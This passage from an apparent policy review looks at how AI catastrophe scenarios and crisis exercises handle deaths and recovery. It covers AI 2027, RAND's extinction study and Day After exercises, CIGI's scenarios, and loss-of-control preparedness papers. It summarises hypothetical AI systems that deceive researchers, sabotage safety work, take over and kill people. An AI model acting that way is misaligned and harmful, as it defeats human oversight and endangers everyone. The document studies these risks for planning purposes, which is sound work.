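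This objection seriously weakens the list of capabilities. An AI system that already ruled would no longer have to hide its plans. It could keep human maintainers alive until robots replaced them, and it could attack the isolated communities as many times as necessary. The figure of 800,000 survivors would also be less reassuring, because an attacker that was still active could keep them from recovering.

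Unlimited time is not enough by itself, though. Let $h$ be the yearly probability that an AI in control kills everyone, and $r$ the yearly probability that people regain control for good. If both are small and stay constant, the chance that extinction comes first is approximately

$$P=\frac{h}{h+r}$$

If people can never regain control, $r$ is zero, and extinction is eventually certain for any $h$ above zero. With $h$ at 0.1 per cent and $r$ at 1 per cent, the chance of extinction is about 9 per cent. Both figures are invented, but the formula shows that the objection requires both a lasting loss of control and a reason for the AI to kill people. If the AI wanted to keep its human workforce, $h$ would be close to zero.

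The Dutch example can support either side. Germany killed few people in taking control of the Netherlands, then deported and murdered about 100,000 Jews, roughly three quarters of the country's Jewish population. Control made mass killing far easier than it would have been from outside the country. But the occupation lasted five years, and other countries' armies ended it. In a worldwide loss of control there would be no outside army, so a planner would want to know what else could end it.

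The Observatory also objects that RAND's team tried to predict the methods of something much more intelligent than itself, and that such a system wouldn't be limited to three kinds of attack. One answer is that even a more intelligent attacker would have a finite number of warheads and would have to reach people on remote islands, and estimating these physical limits doesn't require predicting the attacker's methods. This answer works better for the nuclear scenario, where the weapons already exist and others have counted them, than for technologies that nobody has invented yet.

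Another reply is that RAND deliberately chose a narrow question: whether AI could carry out an attempt at extinction with identifiable means. RAND never claimed that a nuclear war with survivors would be acceptable. Extinction also has its own research literature, which the review *Extinction of the human species* surveys along with the ethical debates about studying it. Vermeer also addressed loss of control in another 2025 RAND paper, on technical options for countering a rogue AI, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites.

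The defence of a narrow question is fair, and a narrow question calls for scenarios that someone can check. An argument that a superior intelligence would eventually find some way to kill everyone is much harder to test. The Observatory accepts that calculation could do little to prove or disprove the kind of takeover it has in mind. It also thinks the full study is more nuanced than Vermeer's article and gives more reason for concern.

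The narrow focus on extinction becomes a problem when the article discusses policy. Vermeer rejects stopping AI development as a precaution, arguing that people value AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain" catastrophe. That comparison should weigh the benefits against every serious harm, including the wars and pandemics that the extinction test counted as zero. Vermeer mentions lesser harms, described as "more certain to occur", but only to say that the same responsible development would reduce them too.

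## Written scenarios of how AI development could end

Vermeer's team started with ways of killing people and worked out who would survive. Most scenario writers start in the present and move forward one plausible step at a time. This suits mechanism analysis, because each event has to lead to the next. It could also suit consequence analysis, since a writer can add chapters after the catastrophe. Counting chapters and words shows roughly how much of a scenario is devoted to each kind of analysis.

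### The two endings of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the story in April 2025. The five writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, and started over many times before they had a version they found plausible.

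OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think roughly 50 times as fast as people. Agent-4's goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model, and its vote determines which of the two endings follows.

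In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. During 2028 the United States and China both let AI manage special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems negotiate a sham peace and hand power to a joint successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

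In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, brings in outside researchers, catches the model lying and shuts it down. The company then builds successors whose reasoning people can read, while the president arranges for its American rivals to sell it most of their computing power. The two countries' AI systems again negotiate a treaty, but this time the American one reports the talks honestly to the White House. By 2030 most people are prosperous, and countries are joining a world government that the United States plainly controls.

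### Where the detail lies

The path to the race ending has 20 dated chapters. Leaving out footnotes, their subjects compare as follows:

| Subject | Chapters that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | 12 |
| AI speeding up AI research | At least 9 |
| Amounts of computing power | At least 6 |
| Deaths in the takeover | 1 |
| Survivors of the attack | 1 |

Classifying a chapter or two differently would not remove the imbalance. The account of the killing is three sentences long, 71 words in all, which is only slightly longer than a footnote on where China gets its AI chips. Consensus-1 releases a dozen slow-acting pathogens in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Robots scan the victims' brains, and another footnote includes the joke that perhaps only a few people really died.

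Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the killing of survivors in half a sentence, in which drones kill people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. This is among the least detailed steps in their story, although RAND's extinction study had treated isolated communities as the main obstacle to killing everyone with a pathogen. The story partly addresses that obstacle, because the AI already controls a worldwide robot economy when it attacks, and an earlier footnote mentions undersea drones that can track submarines. But it doesn't explain how long the search takes or how the drones find everyone on remote islands and in mountain valleys.

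In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an aftermath only for the AI. They spend about 170 words on it, more than twice as many as on the killing, and describe rings of satellites around the sun, an Earth covered in laboratories, and human-like creatures bred to approve of everything they see.

"AI 2027" describes how people live in much more detail in its slowdown ending, where humanity survives, than in its race ending. The slowdown ending's chapter on 2029 covers basic income, growing inequality, the scarcity of Manhattan penthouses, a turn to religion and a government surveillance system. It mentions the effects of a war between the United States and China, which a treaty prevents, only in a remark that video games and films of 2028 depict such a war in horrifying detail.

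AI 2027 describes the pace of AI progress it depicts for 2027 as roughly its authors' median guess, and they think progress could be up to five times faster or slower. It describes everything after 2026 as much less predictable than the period before.

### The 2026 sequel

Millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, read the *AI 2027* scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway acceleration of AI research and verify each other's compliance. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after about a decade of work on keeping it under control.

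Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work.

The team responded to its own catastrophic ending mainly with a plan to avoid it. Like the slowdown ending, the plan includes some detail about ordinary life. For example, it has only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

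### RAND's eight futures

A different RAND team, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), wrote scenarios about the balance of power between countries in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted the scenarios from existing research and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They sorted the scenarios by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by who gains power from it.

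| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Each scenario is a short story followed by a discussion of its assumptions. In the first, for example, American and allied companies adopt AGI quickly while export controls hold back China and Russia. The assumptions discussed include that allies keep cooperating on chips and that developers can control their systems.

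The Corked Bottle is the scenario most relevant to consequence analysis, because in it something has already gone badly wrong. In a newsletter reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025), RAND summarises it in one sentence: the world halts AGI development after a "large-scale AI malfunction". The summary gives the political reaction but not the damage that caused it, which could be a week without card payments or a million deaths. The scenario and its assumptions take up about two pages of the report, and Mushroom Cloud Computing, in which a war stops development, takes up about one.

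The system for sorting the scenarios also does not account for the amount of harm. Pavel and colleagues define the last column as futures in which AGI development stops before it succeeds and so "has no impact on geopolitics". This makes sense if the question is how a finished AGI would affect the balance of power, but a malfunction that frightens every government into stopping, or a war over data centres, could also change world politics a great deal. Similarly, the column for both sides losing power could include a future in which private groups peacefully overtake the two governments and one in which half of each country's population dies.

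Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, arguing that even a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a response. They quote the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Their argument is a good reason to study unlikely futures, but it makes the size of the harm more important, because a government would want to spend far more on preventing a malfunction that kills 10 million people than on preventing an equally likely one that kills 1,000.

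### The Canadian scenarios

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, wrote its scenarios for officials who might have to respond. On 26 March 2025 it held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, CIGI, 2026) presents the scenarios and summarises the discussion.

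All the scenarios are set in 2030, although the authors note that 2027 or 2035 would work equally well. They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures, then selected five, favouring extreme cases that they thought governments were neglecting. In the table, "ASI" means artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
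|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Close to AGI and mostly controllable | Critical systems fail and people lose influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | War between the powers that own them |
| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | Human extinction or disempowerment |

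The story of the rogue ASI divides its length much as the race ending of *AI 2027* does. Eight of its ten paragraphs explain how the system comes to exist, deceives people and gathers resources. The ninth covers the attack, which might use bioweapons and drones or a method nobody can imagine, and the last describes the AI dismantling the Earth for materials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the system will "destroy or disempower humanity", which leaves open whether anyone survives.

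The recommendations go much further into the aftermath than the story does. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare stockpiles, volunteer defence brigades, training programmes and non-digital backup systems, so that public authority can continue after a loss of control. They also recommend physical stores of knowledge in case the internet goes down by accident or a government switches it off.

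Deliberate shutdown is the most interesting case because the people trying to stop the AI cause much of the damage, so an analyst could study that damage without guessing what a superintelligence would do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think containing a rogue ASI might require governments to shut down the internet and most computing facilities for a "prolonged period". Workshop participants discussed an even more drastic measure, destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, and recognised that it would cause mass starvation. They suggested that the closest historical parallel might be Cold War planning for the aftermath of a nuclear war.

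The recommendations do not say how long a shutdown might last or how large the stockpiles should be. A first estimate for food is easy. Canada has about 41 million people. If each needs 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, a supply for 90 days weighs

$$41{,}000{,}000\times 0.6\times 90\approx 2.2\text{ billion kilograms}$$

or 2.2 million tonnes. Canadian farmers harvest more than ten times as much wheat in a typical year. Canada would therefore be less likely to run out of grain than to have trouble milling it, transporting it and paying for it without computers. That is a reason to spend money on paper records, manual controls and fuel for lorries before buying more grain.

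One participant expected such preparations to help in other disasters too, much as wheelchair ramps turned out to help people with prams.

### Does a scenario need an aftermath?

A scenario can reasonably end at the catastrophe, because its purpose is to get people to prevent it. In *AI 2027*, people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, two and a half years before the killing. Leaders could use the detail about chips, spies and committee votes to change what happens, but they could do nothing with an account of late 2030, when everyone is dead. Figures for that year would also be guesses built on several years of earlier guesses.

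Kokotajlo and colleagues don't quite offer this defence. They say the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and their goal is predictive accuracy, although they also hope to start a conversation about reaching better futures. If the goal is accuracy, three sentences on the deaths of some eight billion people are too few, because readers who doubt that an AI could kill everyone have little to check.

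Describing the deaths only briefly is mostly defensible in a scenario that ends in extinction. The opposing view is that leaders cannot weigh an outcome they know only from a sentence. In *AI 2027*, the committee members disagree about whether Agent-4 is really working against them and whether a pause would give China the lead, but none of them argues that an AI takeover would be tolerable. Although a longer description of the deaths might have made the danger more vivid, it would not have settled either disagreement.

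It fails when prevention itself can kill people. Suppose that shutting down the internet and most computers would cause $D_s$ deaths and reduce the probability of a catastrophe with $D_a$ deaths by $\Delta p$. The shutdown saves lives on average only if

$$\Delta p\,D_a>D_s$$

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and the shutdown would kill 8 million, the shutdown has to reduce the probability of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points to save more lives than it takes, in expectation. If the shutdown would kill 800 million, the reduction has to be more than 10 percentage points. An official might have only hours to decide, with little idea of how large the reduction would be. Analysts could at least estimate the number of deaths from a shutdown in advance, from what is known about hospitals, water systems and food distribution.

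The defence is also weak for smaller disasters such as the malfunction in The Corked Bottle. Most people would survive, and governments would have to divide their money between preventing such an event and preparing for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants who role-played an AI crisis wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began.

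Fiction can cover this period, as the Office of Technology Assessment's Charlottesville story did for nuclear war. A similar story could follow a Canadian town through three months of a deliberate internet shutdown. The pharmacist couldn't look up prescriptions, the supermarket couldn't take cards or reorder stock, and the mayor would have to decide who gets diesel.

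## Crisis exercises that begin after an AI emergency has started

Most written scenarios end when the disaster happens. RAND has run tabletop exercises that begin later, with officials deciding what to do after an attack has killed people or a company has made an alarming announcement. Exercises that start there could cover much more of the aftermath.

RAND's "Day After" exercises begin once an AI emergency is under way. In October 2025 Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported that it had held 52 sessions over the previous year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours in total. Sessions last two hours, so they averaged 13 or 14 players. Girven described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", meaning that RAND wants to learn which decisions, capabilities and ready-made plans ("playbooks") a government might need.

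### How a session works

Between 10 and 16 people usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on the emergency, and they ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and agree on what to recommend to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players go through the same steps again and then reconsider their original advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

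The players don't have to prepare. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and politics and technology are much as they are today unless the briefing specifies a change. RAND kept the format simple so that it could repeat each scenario with many different groups.

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are potentially so large, and their details so uncertain, that the US government is likely to develop policy mainly in response to particular crises rather than in advance. A game can help when nobody yet knows which factors matter, because players discover through argument what they need to know before they can decide. The data are notes of these conversations, from which RAND's analysts pick out the main issues and the capabilities and playbooks that players wanted.

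### The nuclear exercises behind the name

The method comes from RAND's work on nuclear weapons, but not from the Cold War damage studies. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports on exercises for the US Air Force about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union broke up. The 239 participants included officials, military officers, congressional staff, defence consultants and journalists.

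Teams of six to 12 people started on "the day of" a crisis, for example when a hostile country brandished nuclear weapons. They then moved to "the day after" someone had used them, and finally went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, to look for ways to prevent the crisis or limit its effects. At each step they wrote a memo to the president.

Someone used nuclear weapons in all four scenarios, but the researchers were studying American policy. In one scenario, two South Asian countries fought a nuclear war, and most players leaned towards staying out because they saw no immediate threat to vital US interests. Estimating the deaths in South Asian cities would not have answered the researchers' question about policy. Millot and colleagues described their conclusions as "not quantitative". They had rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages might have made the results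 look more precise than they were.

RAND soon adapted the format to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise run six times between January and June 1995, about a conflict between Iran and the United States and its allies set around the year 2000. Players learned that officials might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it. They broadly agreed that shutting down an entire infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that it was possible.

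Players were very attracted to the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", although they were unsure how to achieve it. This would be the smallest combination of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that could keep the country functioning during a sophisticated attack. It might include rules encouraging the owners of power grids and pipelines to plan for rapid repair, so the idea is more relevant to recovery than most of what players asked for in the AI exercises 30 years later.

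### Robot Insurgency: 26 deaths and a missing culprit

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group included only one official, while the fourth was made up entirely of officials.

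At the start, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In the second turn, about a week later, the government has established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have taken over factories, and nobody controls them or knows their goals.

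Smith and colleagues assume 26 deaths without explaining how the victims died or where the figure came from, and they give no updated toll for the second turn. With that toll, the crisis is serious enough for cabinet officials to meet, and the government is still able to convene them. The toll is far below the 1,000 deaths that Anthropic has used in its threshold for a catastrophe, although the economic damage might be large enough to qualify.

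All four groups discussed who had launched the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent China from making a further move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

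Players therefore wanted faster ways to trace an attack. That would help, but the best decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let $p$ be the probability that China is responsible, $A$ the harm from confronting China if it is innocent, and $B$ the harm from cooperating if it is guilty. Confrontation does less harm on average only if

$$pB>(1-p)A,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{A}{A+B}$$

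If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the president should confront China once its guilt is more likely than not. If confronting an innocent China would be four times as harmful as failing to confront a guilty one, the president should be more than 80 per cent sure of its guilt first. Better forensic work improves the estimate of $p$, but someone still has to estimate $A$ and $B$, which depend on the consequences of each mistake.

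Players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested defending critical infrastructure and military communications better, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The design of the exercise probably influenced some of these results. RAND withheld the culprit's identity, and players cared about identifying the culprit. All four groups discussed how to shut down digital systems, an option the government was already considering in the scenario. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario and options between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same exercise. The notes are better evidence of what officials would struggle with in this crisis than of which problem matters most in AI emergencies generally.

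### What the players asked for

Smith and colleagues identify seven issues on which the players' advice depended. Three have some connection with consequence analysis:

| What players wanted to know | Nearest of the six questions |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | Pathway |
| Whether similar attacks would follow | Likelihood |
| How to shut down particular systems without shutting down all of them | None |
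| Which infrastructure was most vulnerable | Damage to infrastructure |
| What emergency measures would do to the economy and society | Damage to infrastructure, conditions for survivors |
| How the public would react | Conditions for survivors, in part |
| What the AI wanted and how to communicate with it | Pathway |

The fifth, and most revealing, is that players expected their own emergency measures to have significant side effects but didn't know how large these would be, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them. According to Smith and colleagues, this implies a need for more analysis of how well such measures would work and how else they would affect American society.

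Estimates of harm are most needed for the most drastic options. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Participants in the Canadian workshop linked such weapons to mass starvation, but Smith and colleagues mention them only as the severe end of the range and do not estimate how many people they would harm.

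Players were also unsure which infrastructure to disconnect. They fell back on DHS's general list of critical sectors, but wanted to know which were most at risk and how to take them offline safely. That would require an inventory of the machines in use, agreements with the companies that run them, and perhaps physical off switches, in case attackers disabled the software ones. Some of the companies would be abroad, because the United States imports many robots. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build such switches into a wide range of products.

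The recommendation most relevant to recovery is to have backups of critical infrastructure, "such as finance, food, and health care". All four groups thought the AI might have damaged these systems too badly for them to be easily restored, so they wanted backups to reset them to. The report covers this in two sentences and does not discuss how long a reset would take, which systems should come first or how people would manage in the meantime.

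A bank might need little more than a clean copy of yesterday's accounts. A food distributor also needs lorries, fuel and drivers, and a hospital also needs power, water and medicines. Restoring the hospital's patient records will not help much if its generator has stopped. A generator with four days of fuel would run out between the two turns of the exercise.

Health care appears only as an example in this recommendation. The report does not cover treatment for the injured, illness from unsafe water or care for people who depend on powered medical equipment. Those would be obvious concerns for a health department after an attack on water and electricity. Smith and colleagues list the intelligence agencies and the departments responsible for defence, diplomacy, finance and commerce among those whose officials they invited, but not the Department of Health and Human Services.

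The five playbooks that players wanted have the same emphasis:

- communicating with the public
- cooperating with other countries
- shutting down vulnerable infrastructure
- continuing AI research during a cyberattack, to develop better defences
- rules for engaging an autonomous AI

None of the playbooks is mainly about relief or rebuilding, although players wanted the shutdown plan to avoid "catastrophic impacts on U.S. residents". The only one that mentions continuity is about AI research. The playbook for the public came from two groups, and players in both disagreed over what civilians should do. Some thought people might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

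One group noticed that the AI would probably have entered much of the world's telecommunications network, so officials could not rely on ordinary calls and messages to coordinate any of these plans. An analyst could have added that local officials would also have trouble calling ambulances or telling residents where to find clean water.

### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

Some of RAND's scenarios begin well before anyone is hurt. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which US intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

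Neither event directly kills anyone. Players argued over whether the technical claims were true, how much time they had, and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those most worried about China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The players were therefore weighing two possible disasters, neither of which had happened yet in the exercise.

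The Viral Uplift exercise is much more relevant to deaths and recovery. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In the scenario, the virus causes a global pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

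RAND's summary includes neither a death toll for the pandemic nor the length of time the scenario covers, though the players may have had both. It deals mainly with security policy. Players debated whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, whether to restrict AI models or target particular groups, and how to deter attacks without holding back science and business.

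Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Early warning can save many lives, as the two dam failures showed, and in a pandemic surveillance could also reveal new variants or a second release. These measures do less for people already ill, who need hospital beds and treatment. To compare spending on surveillance and hospitals, a government would have to estimate how many deaths each would prevent.

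Girven also mentioned a forthcoming report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, and planned to combine the findings from all the scenarios. A combined report could help consequence analysis if it compared what players wanted to know about hospitals, food and water in a pandemic and in a cyberattack.

### Exercises with European officials

RAND Europe took the method to Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members over two turns.

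The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has public money and the government's backing. Criminals use it for large-scale cyberattacks. At first the government can pressure the developer, although this means admitting its own mistake and damaging a company it has promoted as a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it, and the government loses most of its influence over how people use it.

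Officials in all three countries had trouble deciding when the attacks became a national crisis. They spent time debating this that they could have spent responding, and afterwards they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. To be of much use, such thresholds would have to be based on consequences. For example, a government could declare a crisis when ten hospitals had turned away emergency patients or 500,000 people had been without water for a day. These figures are invented, but choosing real ones would force officials to consider how much disruption the country could absorb.

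The officials also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Molander and colleagues had recommended a similar assessment for the United States in 1996. Such an assessment would provide much of the information needed to estimate damage, because an analyst who knows which hospitals share a vulnerable system can calculate how many patients would be affected if that system failed.

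Other priorities included independent experts to test AI models, more information from developers, and international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Officials preferred giving specific, practical advice to the members of the public most exposed over issuing broad warnings or staying silent. The priorities in Shamir and colleagues' summary do not include plans for restoring services or supporting the people affected.

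### Can an exercise include consequence analysis?

The "Day After" exercises go further than studies that stop at how an AI system might escape. They place officials in a simulated emergency and identify plans and equipment that could save lives. But they study decisions and do not estimate damage, so no model calculates how many more people would die if the players chose badly. In Robot Insurgency, the damage is given in the briefing.

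The published descriptions of three of the scenarios show where the attention goes:

| Scenario | Opening crisis | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people | Rogue AI agents are responsible and are spreading |
| Two Moonshots | China begins a $200 billion AGI programme | An American company claims to have reached AGI |
| FlowGPT | Criminals misuse a government-backed model | An equally capable open-weight model appears |

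In each case, the second turn introduces a new threat or a new fact about the existing one. No second turn is set during recovery, when the threat is under control and officials are deciding how to restore water, compensate businesses or house people.

The format also assumes that the event has been survivable so far, so that a dozen officials can meet, an expert can brief them, and someone will carry out their orders. The Cold War studies of recovery treated each of these as uncertain after a nuclear attack. The exercises therefore suit a limited AI disaster better than the worst cases in the written scenarios, although Robot Insurgency's second turn could plausibly lead to one of those.

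None of this means that RAND failed at what it set out to do. Girven's stated goal was preparedness, and Smith and colleagues promise only an initial view of issues that policymakers may face. Two hours is not enough time to model a national blackout. But RAND started Robot Insurgency itself and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so no government contract kept it from studying damage in that project.

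RAND has combined an exercise with damage estimates before. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, Roger Molander, who had worked on both the nuclear and the information warfare exercises, described a 2004 exercise about a terrorist nuclear attack on the Port of Long Beach, California. Senior officials, emergency organisations and the owners of critical infrastructure took part. *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (Meade and Molander, 2006) built on that exercise by combining strategic gaming with an analysis of the attack's effects.

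According to OODA Loop, the Long Beach study estimated that the nuclear explosion could kill 60,000 people immediately, expose another 150,000 to hazardous radiation and cause ten times the economic loss of the attacks of 11 September 2001. RAND officials told CBS News that they wanted people to think about the days, weeks and even years afterwards. They had an advantage over anyone studying a rogue AI, because decades of research had established what such an explosion does to a city.

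Pandemic exercises also use large and specific death tolls. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference gave senior leaders a scenario in which extremists use AI to engineer a virus. The virus causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, according to O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. Planners can work with these fictional figures, which imply that about 7 per cent of patients die. If the disease affected all countries in proportion to population, the United States would have about 35 million cases and 2.5 million deaths.

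The death toll in an exercise can also come from a model. Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York in October 2019, simulated a new coronavirus that killed 65 million people within 18 months. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* calls the estimate probably far too high and notes how many assumptions it required. But critics can rerun a model with different assumptions, which they can't do with the 26 deaths in Los Angeles.

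RAND could add something similar to its AI exercises without making them much longer. Before the session, analysts could estimate how many people would lose water, power or medical care under each main option, and for how long. A third turn, set three months later, could show players the results of their choices. The estimates would be rough, but the players in Robot Insurgency asked for this kind of information.

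It would also help with RAND's own plans. Smith and colleagues want to repeat the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly, or in a country that has already invested in protecting its infrastructure, to learn which capabilities are most worth developing. Notes of the discussion can show whether players reach a decision faster or feel more confident about it. To find out whether a capability saves lives, RAND would have to compare the deaths with and without it:

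$$\text{lives saved}=D_{\text{without}}-D_{\text{with}}$$

Both terms have to come from a model of the damage. If the scenario simply includes a smaller death toll for the better-protected country, the benefit is also an assumption.

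## Plans for responding to a loss of control over AI

Players in RAND's crisis exercises wanted ready-made plans, and since 2024 several researchers have begun to write parts of them. A plan could cover four phases. Warning means noticing the danger and alerting people who can act, and containment means stopping the AI system from doing further harm. Relief means providing people with food, water, medical care and shelter, and recovery means restoring what the incident, or the response to it, has broken. Most of the published work covers warning and containment, with much less on relief and recovery.

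### The first 48 hours

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies. In the first, a company uses AI to automate its own research until nobody can control the result. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and users bypass the safeguards that were meant to keep the model from helping them make biological weapons.

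The loss-of-control scenario briefly describes the harm. The AI releases a pathogen disguised as a natural outbreak or a terrorist attack, then a series of deadlier ones, which along with famine "could significantly reduce the human population". Wasil and colleagues consider this story quite unlikely and use it only as an illustration. They concentrate on earlier events because they think the best time to intervene is before AI progress starts to accelerate out of control.

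In the first 48 hours, they want the government to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. Their next stage lasts "weeks to years", about as long as the aftermath of a catastrophe, but it consists of nationalising AI development and seeking an agreement with China. For stolen and published models, they discuss prevention instead of response, since nobody can recall copied weights. But a government could still respond to an outbreak that someone caused with such a model.

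The paper also compares AI with the hazards that the United States already prepares for. The country's official preparedness goal covers prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. FEMA's national risk assessment identifies the realistic threats that would be hardest to manage, their impacts, and the capabilities the country would need. Wasil and colleagues found that AI risk was absent from the 2023 National Preparedness Report and recommended adding AI to the preparedness system.

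That recommendation could matter more for consequence analysis than anything else in the paper, because officials who put AI through FEMA's assessment would have to estimate its impacts. Wasil and colleagues say FEMA's approach inspired theirs, but they don't estimate impacts themselves. They look for gaps in detection, in passing warnings up to senior officials, and in response. Many of their ten recommendations, such as regular interviews with AI company employees, a hotline and resident inspectors, are meant to provide warning. Their response plans, like Gladstone's contingency plans, are mainly about controlling AI development. They would include contact details for AI companies, computing providers and national security staff, whereas a relief plan would also need those of hospitals, water companies and food distributors.

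### When an incident becomes an emergency

A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) applied ideas from emergency planning to loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for RAND. They divided the problem into detection, escalation and containment. On detection, they found no agreement about which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Governments depend heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

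Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials in RAND's European exercises also struggled to identify such thresholds. Somani and colleagues warned that ordinary cybersecurity might not be enough to contain an AI system, and that containment measures might fail if the system had already gained control of significant resources.

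RAND's summary of the report begins with the danger of "widespread disruptions across essential services". Its twelve recommendations include shared definitions, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and research on containment, but none concerns people who lose essential services. The full report may cover civilian harm in more detail.

### What Apollo's grades measure

A threshold for an emergency requires some scale of severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed one after reviewing 130 works and extracting 12 concrete scenarios. They rated each scenario on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three grades:

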